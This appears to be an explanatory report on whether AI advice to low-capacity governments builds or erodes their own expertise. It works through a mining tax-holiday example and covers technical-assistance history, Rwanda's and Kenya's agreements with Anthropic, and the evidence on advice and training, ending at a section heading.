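# AI-provided expertise for low-capacity governments and the risk of lasting dependence

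## What do AI-provided expertise, low state capacity and dependence mean?

Governments short of economists, lawyers, engineers and statisticians have brought them in from abroad since the 1940s, usually at a foreign donor's expense. They can now also consult AI systems. AI-provided expertise is the analysis, advice, drafting or computer code that officials get from such a system, either alongside a human specialist or in place of one. The main questions are whether this help builds or erodes a government's own skills, and who controls the source of the help. Researchers on foreign aid have long asked the same questions about human advisers. Evidence on AI inside ministries is newer and much thinner, so a good deal of the argument is inferred from experience with human advisers.

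### One task: a mining tax proposal

A foreign company that wants to open a mine might ask a small finance ministry for a five-year holiday from income tax, and the minister would have to answer.

The ministry first needs data on construction and running costs, planned output and the company's borrowing, as well as an estimate of future prices. Only the company knows some of this. The work can stall early, as it did in Chad. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which advises governments and lends to them, tried to help officials there forecast oil revenue. According to the IMF's *Managing Natural Resource Wealth Thematic Fund Program Completion Report* (2026), the project ran into data gaps, limited staff engagement, the pandemic and political instability, and it closed after two years of inactivity.

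Once the data has been collected, someone has to build a revenue model. The IMF's *Fiscal Analysis of Resource Industries, FARI* describes the standard tool, a spreadsheet. It starts from the project's yearly cash flow before tax, calculates each payment that the tax terms require, and adds up the payments to get government revenue.

A hypothetical mine costs $400 million to build and then sells $200 million of ore a year for ten years, with running costs of $110 million a year. The state takes a 5 percent royalty on sales, which is $10 million a year. The company deducts its construction cost evenly over the ten years, at $40 million a year. Its annual taxable profit is therefore 200 − 110 − 40 − 10 = $40 million, and income tax at 30 percent is $12 million. In total, the state receives $22 million a year, or $220 million over the life of the mine.

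The holiday costs the state five years of income tax, $60 million, or 27 percent of the total. That understates the loss, because the lost tax would have come early, and money is worth more the sooner it arrives. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the state's receipts are worth $135 million at the time of construction and the lost tax $45 million, about a third. The holiday raises the company's yearly return on its investment from about 11 percent to just under 14 percent.

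If the ore price falls by a fifth, the royalty falls from $10 million to $8 million, but the income tax falls from $12 million to $0.6 million. The treasury loses the same amount if the mine sells its ore to a sister company abroad at a fifth below the market price. Users can't tell from the spreadsheet which has happened. The IMF builds it on the assumptions that the state collects everything it is owed and that companies do no international tax planning, and warns users to read the results with care.

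Mistakes in legal drafting can last for decades. Sierra Leone used to write industrial miners' tax terms into licence agreements that are difficult to modify. According to the IMF's *Sierra Leone* (2024), negotiated concessions and acute weaknesses in tax administration have held back the country's mining revenue.

The hardest step is judging whether the company would build the mine without the tax holiday. If investors in similar mines accept a return of 10 percent, the government would be giving up revenue unnecessarily. If they require 13 percent, refusing the holiday may mean losing the mine. The answer depends on the quality of the ore, what rival countries are offering and whether the company's cost figures are believable. Finally, a named official has to defend the decision to the cabinet, parliament and the company's lawyers, and perhaps again years later, when tax receipts fall short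 of the forecast.

State capacity is a government's ability to choose policies, carry them out and check the results. The mining case needs all three. To check the results, officials can use the same spreadsheet to compare the predicted payments with what each mine actually paid, and look for missing revenue. A low-capacity government has too few skilled staff, too little data or too little money to do much of its own analysis. The label fits particular functions better than whole countries, since a ministry may run its payroll well but have nobody who can value a mine. Domestic expertise means the skills, judgement and institutional memory of a country's own officials, universities and firms, so it doesn't all have to be in the ministry. In Guyana, for example, an IMF project on oil revenue set up a training and internship programme with the national university.

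### Three ways to get it done

Zimbabwe has tried to equip its own staff for this work. With the IMF's help, it formed a modelling group across several agencies, and visiting experts trained the members on real investment cases. After an initial scoping visit, the experts came four times between September 2022 and April 2025, each time for less than two weeks. Gaps of eleven and thirteen months separated the last three visits. The IMF reports that the training contributed to several changes in tax policy, but also that staff left and the group struggled to use the tools routinely between workshops.

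The problem extended beyond Zimbabwe. The IMF's *Mid-Term Review of Progress from January 2017 to September 2021* (2022), an outside evaluation of the same programme, found that private firms and better-paying institutions had hired away trained officials in several countries. At one workshop, scores on multiple-choice questions rose from 37 to 57 percent, while scores on questions that required a calculation rose only from 14 to 17 percent. A ministry that runs its own revenue model has to produce answers itself, which is much harder than recognising correct ones.

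The second way is to bring in outside help. Technical assistance is aid given as knowledge and skilled people (advisers, consultants, training) instead of money. An embedded adviser is an outside expert working day to day inside a government office. A good one could give the ministry a revenue model within weeks and a draft clause soon after. What the staff gain depends on the adviser's role. Nastase, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards reimagined technical assistance*, distinguish doers, partners and facilitators. In the mining case, a doer would build the spreadsheet and write the minister's memo. A partner would contribute the specialised modelling while officials led the work. A facilitator would bring the finance and mining ministries together, help them agree on what the problem is, and leave the analysis to them.

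The doer's role is capacity substitution, in which outsiders do the work of a government's staff without making them better able to do it. Nastase and colleagues think this is reasonable when the government wants a specific product, needs it urgently, or would get little value from keeping the skill in-house. A country that licenses one mine in a generation, for example, has little reason to employ a mining economist. They object more to the fact that donors call nearly everything capacity development and cannot publicly admit to substitution. In a companion article, *Technical assistance*, Nastase, Rajan and colleagues (2021) write that substitution brings quick results but may leave the government dependent on the adviser.

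Real projects mix the roles. In Zimbabwe, according to the IMF's *MNRW FY24 Annual Report*, the modelling lessons came with advice on investment projects the government was then considering. No adviser can fully take over the last step, defending the result. An adviser can write the speaking notes, but the official who remains has to explain the numbers after the contract ends. *Southern perspectives on technical cooperation* (Scott, 2009) reviewed what recipient countries had written about foreign experts and found a recurring complaint that consultants answered more to the donor than to the ministry they worked in.

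The third way is to ask an AI system. The mining projects described above all used human experts, so what follows is an inference from what AI systems do in other offices. An official uploads the company's proposal and the tax code and asks for a revenue model. Within minutes, a current system can return a working spreadsheet, a draft clause and a list of the company's likely objections, and it can redo them at any hour with a different ore price. That availability is a large gain for a group that sees its human trainers once a year. The system can estimate costs from other mines, but it can't determine what this company actually paid for its trucks. An official must still answer to parliament for the decision on the tax holiday, even if the system recommended it.

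An official can complete a task with AI without learning how to do it. The same system can do the whole task or coach someone through it, and usually an official with a deadline chooses between the two. The concern is deskilling, which means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because someone or something else does the task. In a thinly staffed ministry, never acquiring the skill is probably the bigger concern, since there may be no skill yet to lose.

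### The technology in brief

The AI systems in question are mostly large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, draft documents and write code. The learning is called training, and it produces the weights, the many billions of numbers that make up the model. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing power. Inference takes far less per question, but every question needs some. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

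The chatbots most people know are hosted models, which run on a company's computers and which users reach over the internet. The ministry sends its draft clause to those computers and gets an answer back. The company can replace the model with a new version remotely. It can also cut off access, leaving the ministry with only the answers it saved. An open-weight model is one whose weights outsiders can download and keep using without the developer's continued service. To run one, the ministry needs its own machines and people to maintain them, or it can rent machines. A rental provider can still switch its machines off, but the ministry can take the same weights to another provider. AI sovereignty is a state's practical control over the AI it uses, including where it runs, who can change it and who can stop it.

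### Reliance and dependence

A ministry that consults an adviser or an AI system every week relies on it, which is no cause for alarm. Dependence is a narrower condition, in which a government could not perform a function acceptably if an outside source were withdrawn, or replace that source in time. Assessing dependence therefore means asking what would still work without the source and how long it would take to replace.

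Whether a ministry depends on AI varies with the function and the deadline, so counting how often officials use a tool does not measure dependence. Suppose two ministries use the same AI system to assess the same mining proposal. In one, two officials understand the spreadsheet well enough to lower the ore price themselves and explain why the income tax nearly vanishes. Losing the AI would slow them down for two weeks. In the other, nobody can do this. That ministry is dependent if the company's offer lapses in sixty days and hiring a consultant takes six months. If the decision can wait a year, losing the AI would only be an inconvenience.

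A withdrawal test can reveal dependence by checking what staff can still do when the outside adviser or AI system is taken away. The IMF programme's evaluator found something close to an accidental test in at least one country, where meaningful progress happened only while IMF staff or experts were physically present. Nastase and colleagues describe extreme cases, in which long-running aid programmes have gradually taken over so many functions that an entire public service would collapse if they left. Many cases are surely milder. Nearly half of the more than 900 African officials whose answers appear in the Center for Global Development's *Rethinking Technical Assistance* thought their own side could do much of the outside experts' work, though a withdrawal test would be better evidence than their opinion.

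A ministry can depend on outside help without depending on a particular supplier. It may need help with revenue modelling, for example, but be free to choose who provides it and to turn to someone else if that supplier leaves. Mining tax comes fairly close to this. The IMF publishes simplified versions of its spreadsheet in English, French and Spanish, and its evaluator found other organisations using them in their own country work. The IGF, an intergovernmental forum on mining, also offers training, legal advice and help with tax audits through its *Global Mining Tax Initiative*.

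A government depends on one supplier when, for example, only one consultant understands how a ministry's spreadsheet fits together, or one donor pays for nearly everything. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which keeps the official aid statistics, finds in *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) that a single provider supplies most of the aid to several very poor or small island states, as the United States does in Micronesia and the Marshall Islands.

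The remedies differ too. A second supplier protects a ministry against the loss of the first, but doesn't improve its staff's ability to work unaided. Similarly, a contract with a rival AI company or a downloaded open-weight model should protect a ministry against one developer's decision, but officials who can't assess a tax holiday without a language model would still need one after switching.

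### How much outside help there is

According to the Center for Global Development, an average of 13 percent of all official aid between 2018 and 2022 went to technical cooperation, the statistical name for technical assistance. Nastase and colleagues explain that, besides advisers in ministries, the OECD's definition includes education and training grants for people from recipient countries and the pay of teachers working in those countries.

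That share comes from a total that is falling fast. Net aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.3 percent in 2025, the largest annual fall on record, and the OECD projects a further 6.9 percent fall in 2026. On the donors' headline measure, aid fell by 23.1 percent in 2025, to $174.3 billion. The United States accounted for 70 percent of the net decline. Poorer countries fared worse. Direct aid from donor governments to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26.3 percent in 2025, with a further 11.6 percent fall projected for 2026. For the least developed countries, it fell by 25.8 percent in 2025, with a further 10.9 percent fall projected for 2026. The 2025 figures are preliminary, and the European Commission's *OECD Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* gives December 2026 as the date for final ones.

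If technical cooperation kept its 13 percent share, it came to roughly $23 billion in 2025. That is a guess at the order of magnitude, and the share may well have changed. The Center for Global Development sees donors making technical assistance more central to their plans as programme funding declines, so advisers may escape the worst of the cuts. Where they do not, a finance ministry assessing a mining proposal may have to choose between an AI system and no outside help.

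## How do poorer governments get expertise from AI today, and on what terms?

Officials in poorer countries get help from AI in four main ways. They open an ordinary chatbot, use a tool built for policy work, take advice from outside experts who use AI, or get access through an agreement between their government and an AI company. The agreements get the most publicity, but they mostly cover health, schools and software, so an official who wants help with a tax memo will probably use an ordinary chatbot.

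### Officials using chatbots on their own

There is little direct evidence of how poorer governments get expertise from AI. In early 2026 the OECD interviewed 14 government officials and development agency staff while designing its own AI tool. Many already used AI chatbots for exploratory research, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, but people who agree to discuss an AI tool may well use AI more than their colleagues. None of the 14 came from Africa, though the OECD also held a workshop there.

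Wilton Park's *Harnessing and adopting AI* (2026) records a meeting held that May at a British government conference centre. Participants from governments, companies and universities said that public servants in emerging economies were already using AI for drafting and analysis. They worried about "shadow AI", which usually means staff using AI without their employer's knowledge or approval, and recommended that governments provide approved tools and rules on which data may go into them.

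An official who uses a personal account accepts the AI company's standard terms, which the ministry did not negotiate. In the mining case, that official might upload the investor's confidential cost figures to computers abroad. The conversation that produced the revenue forecast would also be stored in the official's account, so the ministry could lose it when the official left.

### Two tools built for policy work

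The Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University has built a platform for South African policymakers, available to registered users. Its tools give a language model specific documents to work from, which should make fabricated answers less likely. One tool drafts policy briefs by finding open-access academic articles on the official's topic, summarising each one, and combining the summaries with a note on how relevant the research was. Another compares a draft policy with existing national strategies and points out conflicts. A third searches South Africa's treaties with European countries, so that an official about to travel can find the relevant agreement and passage.

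The Policy Innovation Lab reports a significant reduction in invented and biased answers, but gives no figure. It stores only the data it needs for security and compliance, so the platform is safer for sensitive questions than a personal chatbot account. The Lab also trains officials to assess the output critically, but the brief generator's summaries leave out the articles' methods, so officials can't tell from a brief whether a finding rests on a large experiment or a handful of interviews.

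The OECD's AI Policy Toolkit covers only AI policy. An official fills in a questionnaire on up to six areas, such as data governance and computing power, marking each possible measure as absent, planned, in progress or in place. The toolkit then lists the gaps, such as a lack of AI training for civil servants.

For each gap, the toolkit offers examples of what other governments have done. The OECD prepares these in advance from a collection of about 2,300 policy initiatives in more than 80 jurisdictions. Software cuts the documents into short passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so it can find passages close in meaning to a description of the missing policy. Three language models then rate whether each document addresses that policy. The toolkit accepts a document when at least two models rate it as clearly addressing the policy, and drops it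 when none does. OECD analysts check the doubtful cases. The official sees up to three examples from the same region, or up to ten worldwide, and can ask questions about any one document. Each answer appears beside the original page, with the supporting passage marked.

The toolkit is carefully designed for checking where an answer came from, but it does not establish whether the policy worked. Governments submit the examples voluntarily, and the OECD does not vet them for effectiveness. The OECD also released the toolkit without a formal end-to-end test, and has yet to calibrate the three models' ratings against a fixed set of human judgements. The questionnaire leaves out any policy that has no example in the collection, so the toolkit can't alert a government to a gap unless someone else has documented filling it. The OECD plans to look for more examples from lower-income countries.

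The toolkit's language models are all OpenAI's and run on Microsoft's cloud. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, answers the officials' questions. A ministry can therefore come to rely on OpenAI through arrangements the OECD made, without dealing with the company itself. For now the reliance is narrow, because the toolkit answers only questions related to AI policy and could not help a finance ministry with a mining proposal.

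### Outside experts who use AI

Togo is the best-documented case, though it used an older kind of AI than language models. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government wanted to send cash to poor households but had few reliable income records. Researchers working with the government used mobile phone records and satellite data to predict who was poor. Between December 2020 and April 2021, Togo used this method to pay about $20 a month to 154,238 people, according to AfricaNewsAnalysis' *African governments become customers for local AI* (2026). Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that the method targeted aid 42 percent more accurately than choosing the poorest districts. Togo later set up a permanent AI and data science programme with the same Berkeley centre, and its AI laboratory now works with more than ten public agencies.

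The payments have been made, but the training that may follow is still largely a plan. In December 2025 Google.org, Google's charitable arm, announced $2 million for the programme, partly to train 70 government data scientists and more than 100 students over two years. If those people stay in government, Togo will have gained domestic expertise as well as a service, but the data scientists could leave for better pay as easily as the mining trainees did.

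Kenya has an agreement closer to policy advice. *Kenya Signs Five-Year AI and Data Pact With Stanford's Hoover Institution* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a working group at Hoover, an American policy research institute, will help apply data and AI to policy, starting with monitoring El Niño, the Pacific warming that disrupts East Africa's rains. The agreement was announced in September 2026, so it is too early to expect results.

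Consultants presumably use chatbots much as other office workers do. A ministry that never signs up for AI may therefore still receive AI output under a consultant's name, without knowing which parts to check more closely. The OECD expects its own toolkit to be used indirectly in this way, and lists development agencies and research institutes that support governments among the toolkit's main users.

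### Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic

On February 17, 2026, the American AI company Anthropic announced a three-year memorandum of understanding with the government of Rwanda. Anthropic (2026) described it as its first such agreement in Africa to cover several sectors. The agreement grew out of an education partnership that the two launched in November 2025 with ALX, an African company that trains people for technology jobs.

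In health, the first of its three areas, Anthropic is to support the ministry's plans to eliminate cervical cancer and reduce malaria and maternal deaths. The announcement describes this support only in general terms.

The second area is software. Developers in government institutions get Anthropic's language model, Claude, and its programming tool, Claude Code, along with hands-on training and API credits. The credits are a prepaid allowance for requests that the developers' own programs send to Claude. A government team could use them to build a service that answers citizens' questions, for example. Once the credits ran out, someone would have to pay for every answer. Neither party's announcement gives the size of the allowance or the price afterwards.

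The third area continues the education partnership, whose terms are clearer. Anthropic pays for the use of its model and ALX provides the training. According to Rwanda's Ministry of Education in *ALX, Anthropic, and The Government of Rwanda Launch Landmark AI Learning Initiative*, the government contributes policy guidance and access to schools, and has no financial commitments. Up to 2,000 educators and a select group of civil servants take a course in using AI at work, and graduates receive a year's access to Claude tools. ALX also offers Chidi, a tutor built on Claude that is meant to ask students guiding questions instead of giving answers.

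A working group of ALX, Anthropic and the government will record lessons from the pilot to inform Rwanda's national policy on AI in education. Anthropic, the supplier, will therefore help produce the evidence for a policy that affects its own product. It may well know the most about how the pilot went, but Rwanda would be wise to get an independent assessment as well.

Early figures for Chidi measure use and satisfaction but don't show whether anyone learned more. ALX learners across Africa held more than 1,100 conversations with it in two days, and Anthropic reported that nine in ten users had a positive experience. According to Whitehead (2026), in *ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Report First-Year Results of AI Learning Partnership*, the three partners reported first-year results at the end of November 2026. The partners' own account of the teaching programme can't settle whether government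 developers or health officials have become more capable, and even good classroom results would be only indirect evidence about advice to ministries.

### Kenya's joint declaration

Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, met Anthropic's leaders in Silicon Valley in July 2026, as Lusige (2026) reported in *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation*. Kenya and Anthropic signed a joint declaration in New York on September 22. It covers AI skills, research, uses in public services, safety and evaluation, and applications in health and education.

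Kenya's declaration with Anthropic is a framework within which individual ministries and agencies can develop their own programmes with the company, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026). Kenyan law will govern any use of government data in those programmes, and Kenya keeps its authority over public data. Diarra's *Kenya AI Public Administration Deals Signed In New York, No Money Yet* (2026) notes that the declaration came with no money. The terms that matter most to a ministry, such as price and length of access, will depend on what it negotiates later.

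In November 2026 Kenya's outgoing data commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, warned that reliance on foreign technology and limited local technical skill weaken the country's bargaining position with multinational companies. Asked whether Kenya had enough control over data held by foreign companies, Kassait answered "It's a yes and no", according to allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026). The warning was about technology companies in general, but it also applies to the declaration, because a clause on Kenyan law protects data only as far as Kenyan officials can find out what a company does with it, and that could be difficult.

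Kenya is also seeking help elsewhere. Its ICT ministry expects a partnership with India and Italy to provide multilingual voice models and affordable computing power. The Kenya School of Government helps run a course from UNESCO and Oxford University that aims to teach 20,000 officials about AI and digital government, according to the UN's Joint SDG Fund. The course has one advantage over a supplier's training because its organisers don't sell a model.

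### Other suppliers

Anthropic's agreements are unusually visible, but other companies reach poorer governments in other ways. The OECD's toolkit uses OpenAI's models, and Google funding supports Togo's laboratory. Chinese companies have supplied the underlying network equipment for longer. Huawei built roughly 70 percent of Africa's 4G mobile network, according to *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government. But Who is Accountable?* (Sofi, 2026).

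A government that buys AI from a local company may still depend on a foreign supplier. African governments increasingly want home-grown AI so that they can keep sensitive data under local control, but AfricaNewsAnalysis reports that many African developers adapt existing models to local languages and services instead of building their own. A ministry may then get technical support from a local firm that itself relies on a company abroad.

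Governments also promote AI exports. The United States has signed Technology Prosperity Deals with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Sweden, partly to expand sales of American AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, describes these as non-binding memoranda too. Rich countries, however, have far more specialists to negotiate the contracts that follow. African leaders have begun to respond as a group. In May 2026, a summit in Nairobi adopted a declaration that aims to reduce the continent's dependence on concentrated technological powers, according to People Daily's *Forward Summit declaration*.

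### The case for AI advice

In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could match or exceed the record of several East Asian economies, which grew by about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century. He credits that growth to planners who got a few large decisions right, such as promoting exports. The essay's dream scenario is growth of 20 percent a year in the developing world, which would double an economy in under four years. Half of that growth would come from AI-enabled economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology.

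Amodei is less confident about this than about AI's potential in science, because economies are complex and people constrain what can change. He also asks how governments could adopt such advice without giving up self-determination. The argument works best if poor countries lack good decisions more than the means to carry them out. But officials told the OECD that the hardest step was turning a strategy into action with limited technical, legal and budgetary capacity. A chatbot can help plan that work, but governments still need a budget and people to do tasks such as inspecting mines.

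The participants at Wilton Park made a more modest argument, which is easier to accept. They concluded that in overstretched public services, "the risk of non-adoption is comparable to the risks of deployment". They hoped that poorer countries could skip some of the costly computer systems that burden richer ones, and they thought a country could benefit from AI without building leading models. Where the alternative is no help at all, even a rough revenue model would be an improvement if somebody in the ministry could catch its worst mistakes. Both risks will vary by task, so the comparison is a reason to try AI on particular jobs and measure what happens, but it doesn't justify adopting AI everywhere.

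Many of the advocates have a financial interest. Amodei's company supplies Rwanda and has signed with Kenya. Google and the British foreign ministry were partners in the Wilton Park meeting, which drew on a report that Google commissioned from the consultancy PwC. The meeting's recommendations include "cloud-first" policies, and Google sells cloud computing. This doesn't make the arguments wrong, and the companies know their products well, but the claim that AI strengthens a ministry needs evidence from people who don't profit from its use.

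### Does a non-binding agreement create binding reliance?

Javaid Iqbal Sofi, a public policy researcher at Virginia Tech, sharply criticized the Rwandan agreement in March 2026. Sofi argues that the memorandum is non-binding, but the reliance it creates is not easy to undo. Government developers learn Anthropic's tools with free credits, and health officials design their procedures around its model. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they make leaving difficult. If Anthropic then retires a model, raises its prices or changes how it handles data, it is unclear who could hold it to account or insist on new terms.

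Sofi thinks Rwanda's government is making a calculated bet on attracting technology companies early, and will probably see real benefits. But Sofi objects that nobody outside the two parties had a right to examine the terms. Medical trials need approval from an ethics board, whereas no rule anywhere required an outside review of this agreement. Sofi wants disclosure, external review, and standard terms on pricing and the retirement of models. A later section examines protections of this kind.

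The comparison with Huawei partly supports this. Some African governments now find it too expensive and politically difficult to replace the company's network equipment. Switching software to another AI model is much cheaper than replacing physical equipment such as mobile masts, but the cost depends on what a ministry has built. If Rwandan developers use Claude Code to write a payroll program, the government keeps the program and can run it without Anthropic. But a health service that sends every patient's question to Claude would stop working if it lost access, until staff had connected and tested another model.

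Sofi wrote only a month after the announcement, so the claim that Anthropic had already become essential infrastructure in three areas of Rwandan public life is better read as a forecast. The memorandum's loose terms also leave Rwanda free to walk away, whereas a binding ten-year contract to buy Claude would have created more dependence.

The company and the government reply that the partnership is meant to build Rwanda's own abilities. Elizabeth Kelly, who leads Anthropic's work on socially beneficial uses of AI, said that training and technical support would let teachers, health workers and public servants use AI "safely and independently". Anthropic also promises "local autonomy over how new technologies are introduced". Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation likewise stresses country ownership and stronger institutions in *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to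 advance AI*.

Training answers some of the criticism, because developers who understand what they have built can move it to another supplier. A government without them would be in a much weaker position. But the announcements mostly promise to teach people to use Claude well, rather than to do the work without it. Autonomy over how a technology is introduced also offers little protection against its removal, which became a practical concern in June 2026, when two leading models were withdrawn. Rwanda could test how well it would cope with a withdrawal by asking a trained team to maintain one of its new services for a week without Claude, and then to move that service to a different model.

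## What did decades of technical assistance achieve?

Donors once expected technical assistance to eventually become unnecessary. As colonies became independent after the Second World War, donors sent experts to work in their public administrations. They paired many experts with a local official, called a counterpart, who would learn on the job and then take over. More recruits would train at foreign universities on scholarships, and the number of foreign experts would gradually fall to zero.

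*Technical Cooperation in Transition* (Grevstad and Hauglin, 1994) concluded that this strategy had failed. The review, written for Norway's foreign ministry, found that most African countries still relied on foreign experts for core functions of public administration. By then, technical assistance cost around $20 billion a year worldwide. Most later reviewers have been critical too, yet economists who measure the effects of advice and training often find worthwhile gains. All these studies looked at human advisers and trainers, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

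### What the critics meant by failure

*Rethinking technical cooperation* (Berg, 1993), a United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) book on Africa, was a starting point for the Norwegian review. According to Grevstad and Hauglin's summary, Elliot Berg judged technical assistance by whether it helped African governments make policy and manage their economies on their own. He found that pairing experts with local counterparts was unsuitable for building capacity, and that some advisers were actually filling vacant posts. Donors provided the help free, as a package that governments could only accept or refuse, so officials had little reason to compare its cost and quality or to feel committed to it. Working conditions were also so poor that many professionals left or took on private work to earn enough to live on.

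Berg accepted that donors would go on filling posts, but he wanted them to admit it and to agree with the government on when local staff would take over and how they would be trained. He also suggested more use of local consultants and short coaching visits by foreign experts. The IMF's mining tax training in Zimbabwe resembles the coaching model. Berg thought the local staff's commitment would limit how well such coaching worked.

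Grevstad and Hauglin also found that evaluators had reported some satisfactory results from foreign experts, mainly in engineering, but mostly poor ones where the experts were supposed to improve an institution's administration. One likely reason is that a bridge still carries traffic after the engineer goes home, whereas a budget office has to produce a new budget every year. A mining revenue model falls in between, because a consultant can deliver a finished spreadsheet but somebody has to update it when prices or tax rules change.

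UNDP returned to the subject about ten years after Berg, in six countries: Bangladesh, Bolivia, Egypt, the Kyrgyz Republic, the Philippines and Uganda. The research teams, mostly from local universities and policy institutes, relied mainly on interviews with people in government, donor agencies and other organisations. Introducing the results in *Developing capacity through technical cooperation*, Browne (2002) notes that development agencies usually rated over 60 percent of their projects "effective". But after half a century and more than a million technical assistance projects, aid had not become redundant. Many projects followed one another with the same objectives and recipients.

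Both findings can be true. Suppose a customs service has a backlog of disputed cases, and a donor pays for a three-year project that clears it. The evaluator rates the project effective, but the backlog returns and the donor pays for another project. After five such projects, all rated effective, the customs service still can't keep up with disputed cases by itself.

Technical assistance was much larger relative to the economy in some of the six countries than in others. By the rough figures available, it was worth 5 percent of GDP and 27 percent of government revenue in Uganda in 1999, but averaged only 0.3 percent of GDP in the Philippines over most of the 1990s.

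Other reviewers used other standards:

- **Comparison with other aid.** Gwin and Disch, in *Capacity Building in Africa*, a World Bank evaluation, found that the Bank's public sector and technical assistance projects in Africa succeeded less often than its projects in general. Sida's *Institution Building as a Development Assistance Method*, a literature review for Sweden's aid agency, likewise concluded that agencies seemed worse at building institutions than at other work, partly because the task is inherently hard.
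- **Value for money.** Megersa (2019), in *The Effectiveness of Technical Assistance in Middle Income Countries*, found the results largely unsatisfactory, particularly given how much donors had spent.
- **Better government.** Interpeace's *On the Record* (2015) judged technical assistance by whether governments functioned better, and called its overall effectiveness "limited at best".
- **Breadth.** Ismail (2019), in *Technical Assistance and Capacity Building in International Development*, found improvement in particular institutions, "islands of excellence", but no broad gain in capacity.

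These reviews provide less evidence than their number suggests. Megersa and Ismail are not fully independent, for example, because both cite the same 2019 study by Cox and Norrington-Davies. Ismail also found few evaluations to review, partly because results can take years to appear. In global health, *Defining and assessing evidence for the effectiveness of technical assistance* (2012) reported limited evidence that the help worked, which does not mean it failed, and called for more rigorous evaluation.

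Interviews can show that a ministry is still weak, but not how weak it would have been without advisers. Mary Hilderbrand of Harvard University, who directed the UNDP country studies, cautions that failed assistance is not necessarily to blame for weak capacity, and that successful assistance usually contributes little to strong capacity. A country's history, politics and economy matter more.

### How much revenue does tax advice bring in?

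Tax advice is easier to study because governments record what they collect. The Center for Global Development's *How to Do Technical Assistance (Well)* cites a finding that when the IMF gives a country 10 percent more technical assistance, revenue from value-added tax (VAT), a tax on sales, supposedly rises by one percentage point of GDP.

This looks like a misreading. The figure appears to come from *Technical assistance, consumption tax nexus*, a study of 103 countries by Darkey and Williams (2025). They write that the ratio of VAT to GDP rises "by about 1%", which almost certainly means 1 percent of its existing level. An earlier paper by the same two economists and a colleague measures the effect of advice on tax as a relative change.

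If a country collects 6 percent of its GDP in VAT, a rise of one percentage point would take it to 7 percent, but a rise of 1 percent would take it only to 6.06 percent. A one-point rise for each 10 percent increase in advice would also imply, implausibly, that seven successive increases, which would nearly double the amount of advice, would raise VAT from 6 to 13 percent of GDP. With a 1 percent rise each time, VAT would reach about 6.4 percent.

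The earlier paper, *A Time to Build* (Chami, Darkey and Williams, 2021), covers all taxes and uses data on 115 countries from 2000 to 2018. It measures the IMF's tax advice in expert-years of 240 working days and estimates how tax revenue moved with it, after allowing for other influences such as income and trade. In the long run, 10 percent more advice went with a tax-to-GDP ratio about 0.4 percent higher across all the countries, and 1.2 percent higher in low-income countries. These are also relative changes, not percentage points. Leaving out countries rich in natural resources lowered the overall figure to about 0.2 percent.

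Even the corrected numbers imply a very high return. A low-income country with a $10 billion economy that collects 12 percent of GDP in tax raises $1.2 billion a year. If it had been receiving two expert-years of advice annually, 10 percent more would be 48 working days. If that increase raised tax revenue by 1.2 percent, the government would gain $14.4 million a year, or $300,000 for each extra day of advice.

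Good tax advice may well be a bargain, but a return this high suggests that something else was also raising revenue. A government determined to collect more tax will probably ask for more advice, and it will also take other steps, such as hiring auditors and closing loopholes. To separate these effects, Chami and colleagues looked for factors that influence how much advice a country gets but don't otherwise affect its tax revenue. One factor they chose, whether the country had an IMF lending programme, is doubtful because those programmes often require governments to raise revenue, and they cite research finding that such conditions work. They acknowledge that better choices may exist.

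The estimate for low-income countries is based on only 19 countries. It also implies that tax revenue falls as a share of GDP as these countries grow richer, the opposite of what the researchers expected. All three researchers wrote for the IMF, which provides the advice. Their work is some evidence that tax advice helps, but the exact percentages deserve little confidence.

### Studies with a comparison group

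There are only about 200 national governments, so cross-country studies will always have small samples. Local governments number in the thousands, which makes it easier to compare those that received advice with similar ones that did not.

Researchers studied programmes in Chile and Guatemala that financed drinking water and sewerage works through local governments. Some recipients got technical assistance as well as money. To isolate the effect of the advice, the researchers compared how results changed over time for these recipients and for similar ones that got only money. According to the Center for Global Development, the advice improved outcomes by a further 4 to 20 percent, at a fairly low cost. In Brazil, the state government of Ceará advised mayors on education, and pupils' test scores improved.

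Even with matching, the municipalities that got advice may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't see, such as having a more energetic mayor. The advice in Chile, Guatemala and Brazil also came through domestic programmes, whose advisers presumably knew the language, law and local politics better than most foreign consultants would.

A randomised trial deals with hidden differences by using chance to decide who gets the help. *Can training improve organizational culture?* (2020) describes one that Azulai, Rasul and colleagues ran with Ghana's civil service. For one year, the civil service added a new module to its standard training for mid-level officials in central government and gave it to a random selection of them, aiming to make them more open to new ways of working. The Center for Global Development describes the module as a one-day course. Some officials took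 it individually, and others took it with their whole unit.

Six to eighteen months later, the training had improved workplace culture and performance, and independent auditors confirmed that productivity had risen. The gains came entirely from officials who had trained as individuals. Training whole units together had no effect, which is surprising, since colleagues who learn something together should find it easier to put into practice. Rank may be part of the explanation. *Ideas Generation in Hierarchical Bureaucracies*, by Fornasari, Rasul and colleagues, reports that junior staff in Ghana's ministries feel unable to raise new ideas, and their boss would presumably attend a course for the whole unit.

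The trial is unusually strong evidence for this field. According to the International Growth Centre's *Training for productivity*, the World Bank had invested more than $7.5 billion in civil service training and similar capacity building, but evidence of how this affected officials' work remained scarce. However, the trial tested only one kind of help. The civil service's own staff taught the course through its existing training system (Rasul, Rogger and Williams, 2019, *Training for Productivity*), which is very different from having a foreign economist spend two years in a finance ministry.

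### Consultants outside the aid system

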